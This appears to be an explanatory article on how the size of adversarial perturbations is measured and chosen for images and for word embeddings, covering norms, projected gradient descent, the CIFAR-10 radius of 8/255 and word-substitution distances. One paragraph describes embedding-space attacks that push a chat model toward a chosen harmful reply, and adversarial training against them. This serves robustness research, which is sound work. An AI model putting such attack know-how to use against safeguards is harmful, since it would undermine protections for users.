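# Adversarial perturbations of word embeddings and of images: why their sizes differ

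## What a perturbation is and how its size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that is meant to make the model err. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, in which researchers repeatedly compute such changes against the current version of the model and train it to give the right answer anyway. Researchers first developed the method on images, where a change too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one, and later applied it to language models. There they have to decide afresh how large a change the model should withstand, because a size that makes sense for pixels does not carry over to words.

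### Images and texts as vectors

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Each number lies on a fixed scale, from 0 to 255 or, after division by 255, from 0 to 1. A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of 3,072 numbers that the attacker adds to the first to produce an altered picture.

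A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels, so adding a small amount to one makes no sense. The model therefore looks each number up in a table that holds one vector, the embedding, for every token. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) writes this table as a matrix with one column per token. Looking up a column is the same as multiplying the matrix by a "one-hot" vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. A text of n tokens becomes n embeddings of d numbers each, stacked in a matrix X.

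Each entry of a one-hot vector is either 0 or 1, so the vector cannot be changed by a small amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, gave this as their reason for perturbing word embeddings, whose entries can change by any amount. A slightly changed embedding does not belong to any word, so no typed text can produce it. In BERT-tiny, a small text model with 30,522 tokens, even the two closest embeddings differ by 0.030 in at least one entry, according to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

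### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner problem, the max, by finding the permitted δ that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer problem, the min, by finding parameters that keep the loss low even for that δ. The radius ε limits how long δ may be. If training brings the loss close to zero for every permitted δ, no attack inside the region can succeed, though attacks outside it still might.

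For text, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, keep the same problem and put the matrix of embeddings where the image was:

min over θ of the average over (X, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, y) ]

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, define image and embedding perturbations side by side. The image version also requires every entry of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, while embeddings may take any value. We can therefore use the pixel range to judge when a radius is absurdly large, but embeddings have no such range. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

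Training a chat model still involves an inner and an outer problem, but with a different loss. The attacker wants one particular harmful reply, so the inner problem is to find the δ that makes this reply most likely. The outer problem is to train the model so that, under the same δ, a refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The permitted region does not have to be a ball of radius ε. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) also computes guarantees for a region of synonym substitutions.

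### Three ways to measure length

The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε needs a norm, a rule that assigns a length to a vector. Take δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0.12).

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144) = 0.13. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, here 0.12. The Frobenius norm is the ℓ2 norm of all the entries of a matrix taken together. If four tokens each receive the perturbation above, the Frobenius norm is √(4 × 0.0169) = 0.26. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes a cruder measure alongside the Frobenius norm, the number of words whose embeddings have changed at all. That number is four here, however large the changes are.

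For any vector x of d numbers,

‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖2 ≤ √d · ‖x‖∞

The left side holds because the sum of squares includes the largest square, and the right side holds because the sum has d squares, none larger than that one. For the three numbers above, the inequality becomes 0.12 ≤ 0.13 ≤ 0.21. The two norms are equal when only one entry is nonzero, and they differ most when all entries have the same size.

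The choice of norm matters far more for a perturbation with thousands of numbers than for one with three. Under an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, no pixel value can change by more than about 0.031. But each image has 3,072 values, so the perturbation's ℓ2 length can reach √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) reports how far a word's embedding is from that of the nearest vocabulary word that would change the predicted label if it replaced the original. For a one-layer classifier of Yelp reviews, the average distance over the positions in ten test sentences was 0.155 in ℓ∞, 1.0 in ℓ2, and 13.9 in ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute entries). A reader who saw only one of these figures could mistake the model for fragile or sturdy.

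### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats three operations.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ. Each entry of g is the rate at which the loss rises when the matching entry of δ rises.
2. Move δ a distance α in the direction of g. Under the ℓ2 or Frobenius norm, this means dividing g by its own length and multiplying by α. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Mądry and colleagues use only the signs of g, so that every entry moves by α.
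3. If δ has left the permitted region, project it, which means replacing it by the nearest point inside.

Zhu and colleagues write the whole step for embeddings as δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α g / ‖g‖F), where Π is the projection and ‖·‖F is the Frobenius norm. The procedure is called "descent" by convention, although it climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

The same gradient and the same ε can produce different perturbations under different norms. Suppose that δ starts at zero, the gradient is (3, −4, 12), the step size α is 0.13 and ε is 0.1. The gradient has length 13, so the step moves δ to (0.03, −0.04, 0.12). The ℓ2 norm of this point is 0.13, which exceeds ε, so the ℓ2 projection shrinks all three entries by the same factor, to (0.023, −0.031, 0.092). The ℓ∞ projection reduces only the last entry, because the other two are already within ε of zero, and gives (0.03, −0.04,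 0.1).

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the region and take seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Seven steps could move a pixel value by 14 units, so projection may be needed to keep it within 8 units of the original. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so taking a single step of length ε, as Miyato and colleagues do, reduces computation. However, image networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against one-step perturbations with a large ε showed no robustness against PGD.

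A perturbation's direction matters as much as its length. A random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so random noise of length ε barely raises the loss. When Miyato and colleagues replaced their adversarial perturbations with random ones on a set of film reviews, every adversarial variant performed better than every random variant.

There is good but indirect evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. Zhu and colleagues ran it from 100 random starts on the embeddings of RoBERTa, a language model, and got almost the same value each time. A rare, much worse perturbation could still exist that following gradients would not find, as Mądry and colleagues concede for images.

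### What a bare value of ε leaves open

Papers can report perturbation sizes on different scales, which makes them easy to misread. Mądry and colleagues train with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, and with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where they run from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 radius is 0.031, so the MNIST radius is almost ten times larger.

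For embeddings, a reader has to know the norm, what the limit covers, and whether the number is absolute or relative.

Xhonneux and colleagues limit the perturbation of each token separately, as do Fu and Wang. Zhu and colleagues limit the Frobenius norm of the perturbation over the whole sequence. If that limit is ε and all n tokens move equally far, each can move at most ε/√n, so each token can move less in a long text than in a short one. The attacker can also put the whole perturbation on one token. If each token instead has its own limit of ε, the norm over the whole sequence can reach √n · ε.

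In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2020) object that a limit on the whole sequence ignores that some tokens matter far more to the task than others. They multiply each token's perturbation by the ratio of its length to that of the longest perturbation in the sequence, so the longest is unchanged and the others shrink. They then project the whole sequence's perturbation to keep it within the overall limit. With the language model BERT, their method scored 80.9 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 78.3 for ordinary training and 79.4 for the method of Zhu and colleagues. The improvement may not come from the limit alone, because Li and Qiu also changed the starting point of the search by storing a perturbation for every token in the vocabulary and reusing it from one text to the next.

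An absolute radius is a fixed number, while a relative radius is a fraction of the typical length of the embeddings. The distinction hardly matters for pixels, whose scale is fixed, but embeddings are parameters, and training can lengthen them. Miyato and colleagues saw that a model could make perturbations of a fixed size negligible by learning very long embeddings, so they normalized the embeddings to prevent this. Xhonneux and colleagues instead set ε in proportion to the average embedding length of each model. Zhu and colleagues use both conventions, training with absolute radii but using 1% of the Frobenius norm of X in one of their robustness checks.

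The table shows how much these choices matter by giving the ℓ2 distances that each reading permits for a text of 25 tokens when ε is 0.1. Each embedding has 100 numbers and an ℓ2 length of 2, so the Frobenius norm of the whole text is 10.

| Reading of ε = 0.1 | Furthest that one token can move | Furthest that every token can move at once | The latter as a share of embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|
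| Frobenius, whole sequence, absolute | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1% |
| ℓ2, each token, absolute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| ℓ2, each token, relative | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Frobenius, whole sequence, relative | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10% |
| ℓ∞, absolute | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

When all tokens move together, the loosest interpretation of the limit allows fifty times as much movement as the strictest. Under ℓ∞, limiting each token is equivalent to applying the same limit to the whole sequence, because the largest entry of the matrix is also the largest entry of some row.

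### Defence and regularization

Researchers train models adversarially for two purposes, and they choose the radius ε differently for each. The first is defence against an attacker. Mądry and colleagues begin by specifying precisely which attacks the model should resist, and for images they want the region of allowed perturbations to capture what people see as similar. Researchers therefore base the radius on criteria outside the model, and they accept any accuracy lost to a larger radius in exchange for the protection.

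The second purpose is regularization, which means constraining a model during training so that it does better on ordinary data it has not seen. Here ε is a setting to tune. Miyato and colleagues chose it by performance on held-out examples, and Zhu and colleagues list a separate best value for each task. A radius chosen this way is not based on what an attacker could do. Miyato and colleagues explained that they proposed their method only as a regularizer because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

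Zhu and colleagues also set security aside, but they call their adversary "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can produce embeddings that no text produces. It can, but only within a distance ε of the original embedding, and an attacker who replaces a word may move the embedding much farther. The claim holds only if ε is large enough to reach the embeddings of the other words.

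Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on the larger ImageNet, yet it raises the scores of language models. Zhu and colleagues describe this contrast as surprising. Part of the explanation may be that image researchers chose their perturbation radii to stop an attacker, while language researchers kept whichever radius scored best.

Work on chat models has returned to defence but still perturbs embeddings, so neither way of choosing ε fully suits it. The attacker types text, and the radius must be large enough to protect against that text but small enough to keep the model useful for ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues chose different relative radii for different models, and they expect that a more exhaustive search of the settings could give better trade-offs.

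## Image classifiers: one small radius for every pixel

The best-known adversarial image is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved its input values up or down by 0.007, a change too faint to see, and GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, then labelled it a gibbon.

### From one brightness level to eight

The radius of 0.007 came from the way computers store pictures. A digital photograph usually has 8 bits for each pixel value, enough for 256 levels, and loses any finer difference. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not change its answer over a difference smaller than the precision of its input. They set the radius ε to the size of one level after GoogLeNet's conversion of levels to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, or about 0.004, so GoogLeNet's scale must have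 been nearly twice as wide.

For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the radius was 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 levels. It was based on what people can read instead of what a file can store, which allowed it to be far larger. Each pixel in these pictures roughly means "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read a digit whose pixels have all shifted by a quarter of the range. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the digits perturbed in this way. Adversarial training reduced that error rate to 17.9% and also cut errors on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

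Intermediate shades matter in CIFAR-10 photographs, so these images tolerate only smaller changes. Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to move by up to eight levels, or 8/255 of the full range. After ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. After adversarial training, that figure was 87.3%, and it fell to 45.8% when the attacker took 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

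Other researchers adopted the number. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. It fixed the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These values came from earlier papers. The radius of 8/255 was still the default in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

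### Why one radius fits every image

Pixel values have the same scale in every picture, at every position and for every network, so a change of eight levels is the same change in brightness wherever the attacker makes it. Training can increase the scale of word embeddings, but not that of pixels. Similarly, when Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed a network's hidden layers, the values in those layers grew during training, and they concluded that it is usually better to perturb the input.

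Nearly every point within the radius is also a valid image. An attacker can change a pixel value of 100 to any of the 17 whole levels from 92 to 108, and any combination of such changes across the 3,072 values is an image that a file can store and a screen can show. Rounding a perturbed value to the nearest level keeps it within the radius, because the radius is a whole number of levels. Only values close to black or white need clipping. An attacker who controls the image file can therefore use almost any perturbation that the training covers, unlike an attacker who types text.

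The remaining condition is an assumption that viewers would give every image in the permitted region the same label. Croce and colleagues explain that researchers choose the region so that every image in it keeps its true label, but neither the norm nor the file format guarantees this. If it holds, researchers can train the network to give the original label throughout the region without teaching it anything false.

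### Why tiny changes suffice

It may seem odd that a network should fail over changes this small. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Its output is w·x, and a perturbation changes it to

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

The attacker wants to make w·δ as large as possible without moving any entry of δ by more than ε. Each entry contributes wᵢδᵢ, which is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum by moving the entry by the full ε in the direction of the weight's sign. Adding up all the entries gives

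max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖1

where ‖w‖1 is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If n weights have an average size of m, the shift is εmn. It grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Each pixel value contributes only a tiny part of the 0.96 shift in the output, about 0.0003 on average. In logistic regression, where the output is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 0.96 is enough to lower confidence in the right label from 60% to 36%. An image with four times as many pixels would allow four times the shift if the average weight stayed the same.

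Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that random noise moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255. The typical shift is then ε‖w‖2, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the worst case. This fits an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained networks on digits with random noise of the full permitted size. The networks still misclassified at least 86.2% of adversarial digits, hardly better than a network trained without noise.

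If the attacker has an ℓ2 radius instead, the same calculation gives a largest possible shift of ε‖w‖2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that under ℓ∞, a model that relies on many weak features is especially exposed, because the attacker can push all of them in the harmful direction at once.

For linear models the argument is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried the same attack on them, replacing the weights by the gradient of the loss:

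δ = ε · sign(gradient)

This "fast gradient sign method" takes a single step and fooled every kind of network tested. Its success supports the linear explanation for ordinary networks, but it is weaker evidence about adversarially trained ones, because Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was close to linear within the ball of radius ε only when ε was fairly small.

### The radius as a share of the image

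A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If the image's pixel values have a root-mean-square intensity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has a length of √3,072 × 0.5, or about 27.7. The perturbation is then about 6% as long as the image.

The number of pixels cancels out of this ratio, leaving (8/255)/0.5, so a larger photograph of the same brightness has the same relative radius. A darker photograph has a higher relative radius, for example 12.5% if its root-mean-square intensity is 0.25.

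RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 leaderboard with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which is 1.8% of the length of the assumed image. A perturbation of this size changes each value by little more than two levels if it is spread evenly. But the attacker can also change a single value by half the scale, which would exceed the ℓ∞ limit.

### What a larger radius costs

Training protects a network only up to about the radius that the trainer chose. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstood perturbations up to its training radius of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after that. A cautious trainer might therefore want a large radius, but the network pays for it on ordinary images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes results for one CIFAR-10 network at several radii, all with the same fast training method that takes one gradient step per image:

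| Radius in training and attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 71.1% | 32.1% |

Raising the training radius from 2/255 to 12/255 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 18 percentage points. The values in the last column fall partly because the attack radius increases too, so they do not show that the third network is more fragile than the first. One-step training can also fail completely at large radii. Two other one-step methods produced networks with zero accuracy under attack at 12/255, although these networks still classified 80.2% and 61.7% of unaltered images correctly.

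*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones to measure the loss of accuracy across the field. The last column below gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images between a robust model and an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

| Images and radius | Robust models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack | Difference from ordinary training, in points |
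|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 |

The two CIFAR-10 rows fit the linear argument. If all weights have the same size, the ℓ∞ radius allows a shift 3.5 times as large as the ℓ2 radius does. Training against the ℓ∞ radius lowers accuracy by about twice as much. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture as a stand-in. Without those models, the CIFAR-100 difference shrinks to 14.0 points, while the other differences change by about half a point or less.

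### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each one tries the images on which the earlier ones failed. Three use gradients, and the fourth only queries the model. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack at a radius of 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 44.04% correctly under the same attack. The best model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), classifies 73.71% correctly under attack and 93.68% when the images are unaltered.

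In Bunzel's comparison, a modified version of that model is the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under attack. A stronger attack has since reduced this to 73.10%, so the 2024 record still stands on this leaderboard. In July 2026, Bunzel found no model there newer than 2024. On CIFAR-100, the best model on RobustBench still gets only 42.66% under attack.

Much of the progress since Mądry and colleagues has come from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network with 300 million synthetic pictures, although CIFAR-10 has only 60,000. They also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The estimate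 is based on their training methods and one family of networks, and better algorithms could lower it.

### The norm ball as a model of people and attackers

A norm ball is a crude description of which changes people notice. Viewers won't notice if a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes some pixel values along every sharp edge between black and white by the full range, 32 times the usual radius, so the ball excludes this harmless change. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2017 and called for better measures of perceptual similarity.

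The ball can also include images that it should exclude. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered test images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network and showed them to three people and GPT-4. These raters judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted what could be seen. Of the invalid images, 39% now showed an object of another class, and for these most of the people made the same mistake as the network. At 8/255, the assumption that the label survives therefore fails for about 7% of the whole test set. The raters were members of the research team, and the share could differ with other viewers. The figure also comes from attacks on a highly robust network, which earlier studies found more likely to deceive people than attacks on an ordinary one.

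Real attackers do not need to keep their changes small. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a pattern of black-and-white stripes could make an autonomous vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. The stripes are visible to anyone, and they change pixels by far more than eight levels.

Croce and colleagues reply that robustness to small perturbations is "necessary but not sufficient". A classifier that fails when each pixel moves by a few levels will not be safe against an attacker with more freedom. They add that training for this robustness has benefits beyond security, including features that transfer better to new tasks and models that are easier to interpret. A norm ball also gives researchers an exact condition they can all test.

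The reply is convincing for radii of one or two levels, because it is hard to imagine so small a change altering the correct label. It needs a qualification at 8/255, where people would relabel some of the perturbed images, and a classifier should not have to keep a label that people would change. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these invalid images from the test, which raises their best network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

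## How far a word substitution moves the input

An attacker can change a pixel in a photograph by a single level, but in a text they have to replace a whole word, which moves the model's input from the old word's embedding to the new word's. Training fixes both embeddings, so the attacker can shorten the move only by choosing a different replacement.

### A substitution as a displacement

Let e(old) and e(new) be the embeddings of the two words. Making the substitution is the same as adding the displacement

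δ = e(new) − e(old)

at the old word's position and nothing anywhere else. Suppose a film review contains the word "good", and a very small model has these embeddings:

e(good) = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1)
e(fine) = (0.5, 0.0, 0.3)
e(great) = (1.0, 0.4, −0.2)

Changing "good" to "fine" adds (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) to the embedding, which has an ℓ2 length of 0.3. Changing it to "great" adds (0.6, 0.6, −0.3), which has a length of 0.9. A trainer who chooses a radius of 0.5 protects the model against "fine" but not against "great". A radius of 0.9 covers both, but also every other point within that distance of "good", including the embeddings of any words that mean something else.

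Substituting one word changes only one row of the text's embedding matrix, so the Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation is also 0.3 or 0.9. If each of 25 tokens can instead move by up to 0.5, the whole perturbation can have a norm of 2.5, but it still cannot turn "good" into "great" because that requires moving a single token by more than 0.5.

### The usual radius of 0.5

In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) train text classifiers on sentences in which an attack algorithm has already replaced words. In an appendix, they compare the resulting perturbations (δ) with those used for images and with fixed perturbations of embeddings. They write that a substitution adds a "substantially large, word pair-specific δ" that is hard to predict or set beforehand, whereas adversarial training normally uses a comparatively small δ of 0.5.

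The value of 0.5 fits methods that fine-tune BERT with a small absolute radius, as Zhu and colleagues did. Miyato and colleagues instead used a radius of 5 on normalized embeddings, and Xhonneux and colleagues used relative radii.

The same number is also used for other quantities. Formento and colleagues themselves limit the angle between the encodings of the original and altered sentences to ε = 0.5 radians. They convert this to a similarity threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.84, and discard altered sentences that fall below it. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) uses 0.5 as the greatest Euclidean distance at which two words count as synonyms. It measures this distance between "counter-fitted" vectors, which are ready-made GloVe word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

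If a classifier used those counter-fitted vectors as its embeddings, a radius of 0.5 around each word would by definition cover every permitted substitution. But BERT learns its own embeddings. Words that are close in the counter-fitted space may not be close in BERT's, so the size of a substitution has to be measured in the embedding space of the model under attack.

### Distances in BERT-tiny

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* measures the ℓ∞ distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to the nearest other one. Each embedding has 128 numbers, so the ℓ2 distance can be up to √128, or about 11.3, times as large.

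| Tokens, ordered by distance to the nearest other token | ℓ∞ distance | Possible ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.030 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 0.07 to 0.81 |
| Median | 0.106 | 0.11 to 1.20 |
| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 0.13 to 1.52 |

The guarantees in the same paper cover perturbations with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the smallest distance in the table and 1–2% of the median. They apply even when every token's embedding changes at once, but the region they cover contains no text other than the original.

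A radius of 0.5 may not be small compared with these distances. If the entries of a displacement followed a normal distribution, its ℓ2 length would be about four times its largest entry, or roughly 0.43 for the median token. A radius of 0.5 on each token would then be enough to move about three quarters of the vocabulary to their nearest neighbours. If the limit applied to the whole sequence, the attacker would have to use nearly all of it on one token to move that token to its nearest neighbour. Distances may be larger in full-size BERT, which has 768 numbers per embedding.

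Distances between word embeddings can differ greatly from one model to another. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a toy toxic-comment classifier with 32-dimensional embeddings. Its closest synonyms are about 0.001 apart in ℓ∞, roughly a thirtieth of the distance between the closest pair of tokens in BERT-tiny. A radius of 0.001 therefore reaches some synonyms in the toy model but no other token in BERT-tiny.

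Even over this short distance, it is hard to guarantee that the classifier's answer won't change. At a radius of 0.001, the method could certify 25.7% of the toy classifier's correct answers when training had limited how much the model amplifies changes, and 0.3% otherwise. This radius is only roughly comparable to the distance of a word substitution, because the guarantee covers changes to all positions at once, while a substitution changes only one.

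### Distances in large language models

The best recent measurements for large models use angles. *LLaCO* (2026), which presents a new kind of text generator, compares the input embeddings of eight open models in its appendix. It takes 4,096 random tokens from each model and finds each token's highest cosine similarity to any other token. A cosine of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

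*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that two embeddings of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. A cosine of 0.32, the median for Llama-3.1-8B, gives a distance of 1.17 embedding lengths.

Real embeddings differ in length, but whatever the new embedding's length, a substitution moves the input by at least ‖e(old)‖ · √(1 − c²). This is the perpendicular distance from e(old) to the line through the origin and the new embedding. The table applies both formulas to the median token of four models.

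| Model | Cosine to the nearest token | Distance if all embeddings are equally long | Shortest possible displacement, as a share of the old embedding's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 1.26 lengths | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 1.17 lengths | 95% |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.42 | 1.08 lengths | 91% |
| Moonlight-16B | 0.48 | 1.02 lengths | 88% |

Replacing a typical token therefore changes its embedding by about as much as removing it would. For 99% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, even the closest substitute moves the embedding by at least 73% of its length.

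The usual perturbation of a CIFAR-10 photograph has about 6% of the image's norm. A word substitution changes only one token, so a fair comparison measures that change against the whole text. If all embeddings have the same norm, a substitution that moves one embedding by 1.17 times that norm changes a 25-token text by 23% of the text's norm. This percentage falls as the text gets longer, and matches the photograph's at about 350 tokens. A substitution is always a large change at its own position, but it can be a small change to a long document as a whole.

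### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

The nearest token is often not a synonym. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that many close pairs of token embeddings in language models were the same word with and without a leading space. Punctuation marks and special tokens were also close together. The distances in the two tables above are therefore lower limits for a substitution that changes the wording, and a synonym may be much farther away.

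Chen and colleagues also worked out an approximate guarantee for substitutions, based on a model that keeps performing well when random noise changes its parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stays at 0.9 or more under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Under the guarantee, the score then stays above one half as long as the combined displacement is below 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004, where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a probability of 0.9. The model may well tolerate larger displacements, but Chen and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of substitutions have a negligible effect.

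Attackers usually choose candidate substitutes from a thesaurus, a separate set of word vectors or a language model's predictions, rather than simply taking the nearest token. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked how many of these candidates are synonyms.

One attack uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to choose substitutes. It replaced 26,600 words across 4,140 news texts. Of the replacements, 20.2% matched the sense in which the text used the word, while 75.4% belonged to another sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is an acceptable substitute for "recommend". WordNet also lists "urge", which fits the sense of pressing for something but makes no sense in this review.

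Chiang and Lee then examined lists of 30 candidates from three other sources. The table gives the average number of candidates of each kind per list.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
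| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The test is strict because a word counts as a synonym only if WordNet lists it as one. Formento and colleagues found that WordNet contains fewer than half of the words that have counter-fitted vectors, so some of the "other words" may be acceptable substitutes. Attacks also filter their candidate lists before using them. Even so, with about one synonym in 30 candidates, many successful attacks must have changed the meaning of the text, and a model that changes its answer in such a case has not necessarily made a mistake.

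A model can resist the attacks that researchers actually run only if it tolerates long displacements to words that are not synonyms. But it also has to be sensitive to many of those same changes to respond properly to what people write, which makes the radius hard to choose.

### Why no one can fix a single value in advance

BERT-tiny has 30,522 tokens, which form 30,522 × 30,521 / 2 pairs, or about 466 million, each with its own displacement. A computer can calculate all of these displacements, but making one radius work for every pair is difficult.

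Replacing a token with an unrelated one moves the embedding a fairly predictable distance. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.9% of token pairs have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. If the two embeddings in such a pair are equally long, the distance between them is 1.34 to 1.48 times their length. The unpredictability that Formento and colleagues describe is mainly in the direction of the displacement and in its length for the few related words that an attacker would want.

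Training with a radius large enough to cover word substitutions can also let the attacker erase the word. For the median token in Llama-3.1-8B, a ball around the embedding needs a radius of 1.17 times the embedding's length to reach the nearest neighbour. That ball also contains the zero vector, which is only one length away. This is similar to letting an image attacker turn any picture grey.

If only synonyms are allowed as substitutes, the measured distance can still depend on which source supplies them, because the sources disagree. Formento and colleagues compared the substitutes that different sources offer for the same word, measuring overlap as the number that two sources share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap between counter-fitted vectors and WordNet averaged 1.6%, and it was only 23.4% for the word with the best match. Two lists of 50 words with an overlap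 of 1.6% have one or two words in common. Even the original GloVe vectors and the counter-fitted vectors made from them had an overlap of only 10.4%. A radius that covers the substitutes from one source may therefore miss most of those from another.

Embeddings also differ between models and move during training. The closest tokens in Moonlight-16B are much more alike than those in Qwen3-8B, so a radius chosen for one model does not suit the other. *Context Staircase* (2026) finds that the arrangement of embeddings first reflects the simplest statistical links between tokens and labels, and that more complex links emerge later in training. A radius chosen early in training may therefore no longer fit by the end.

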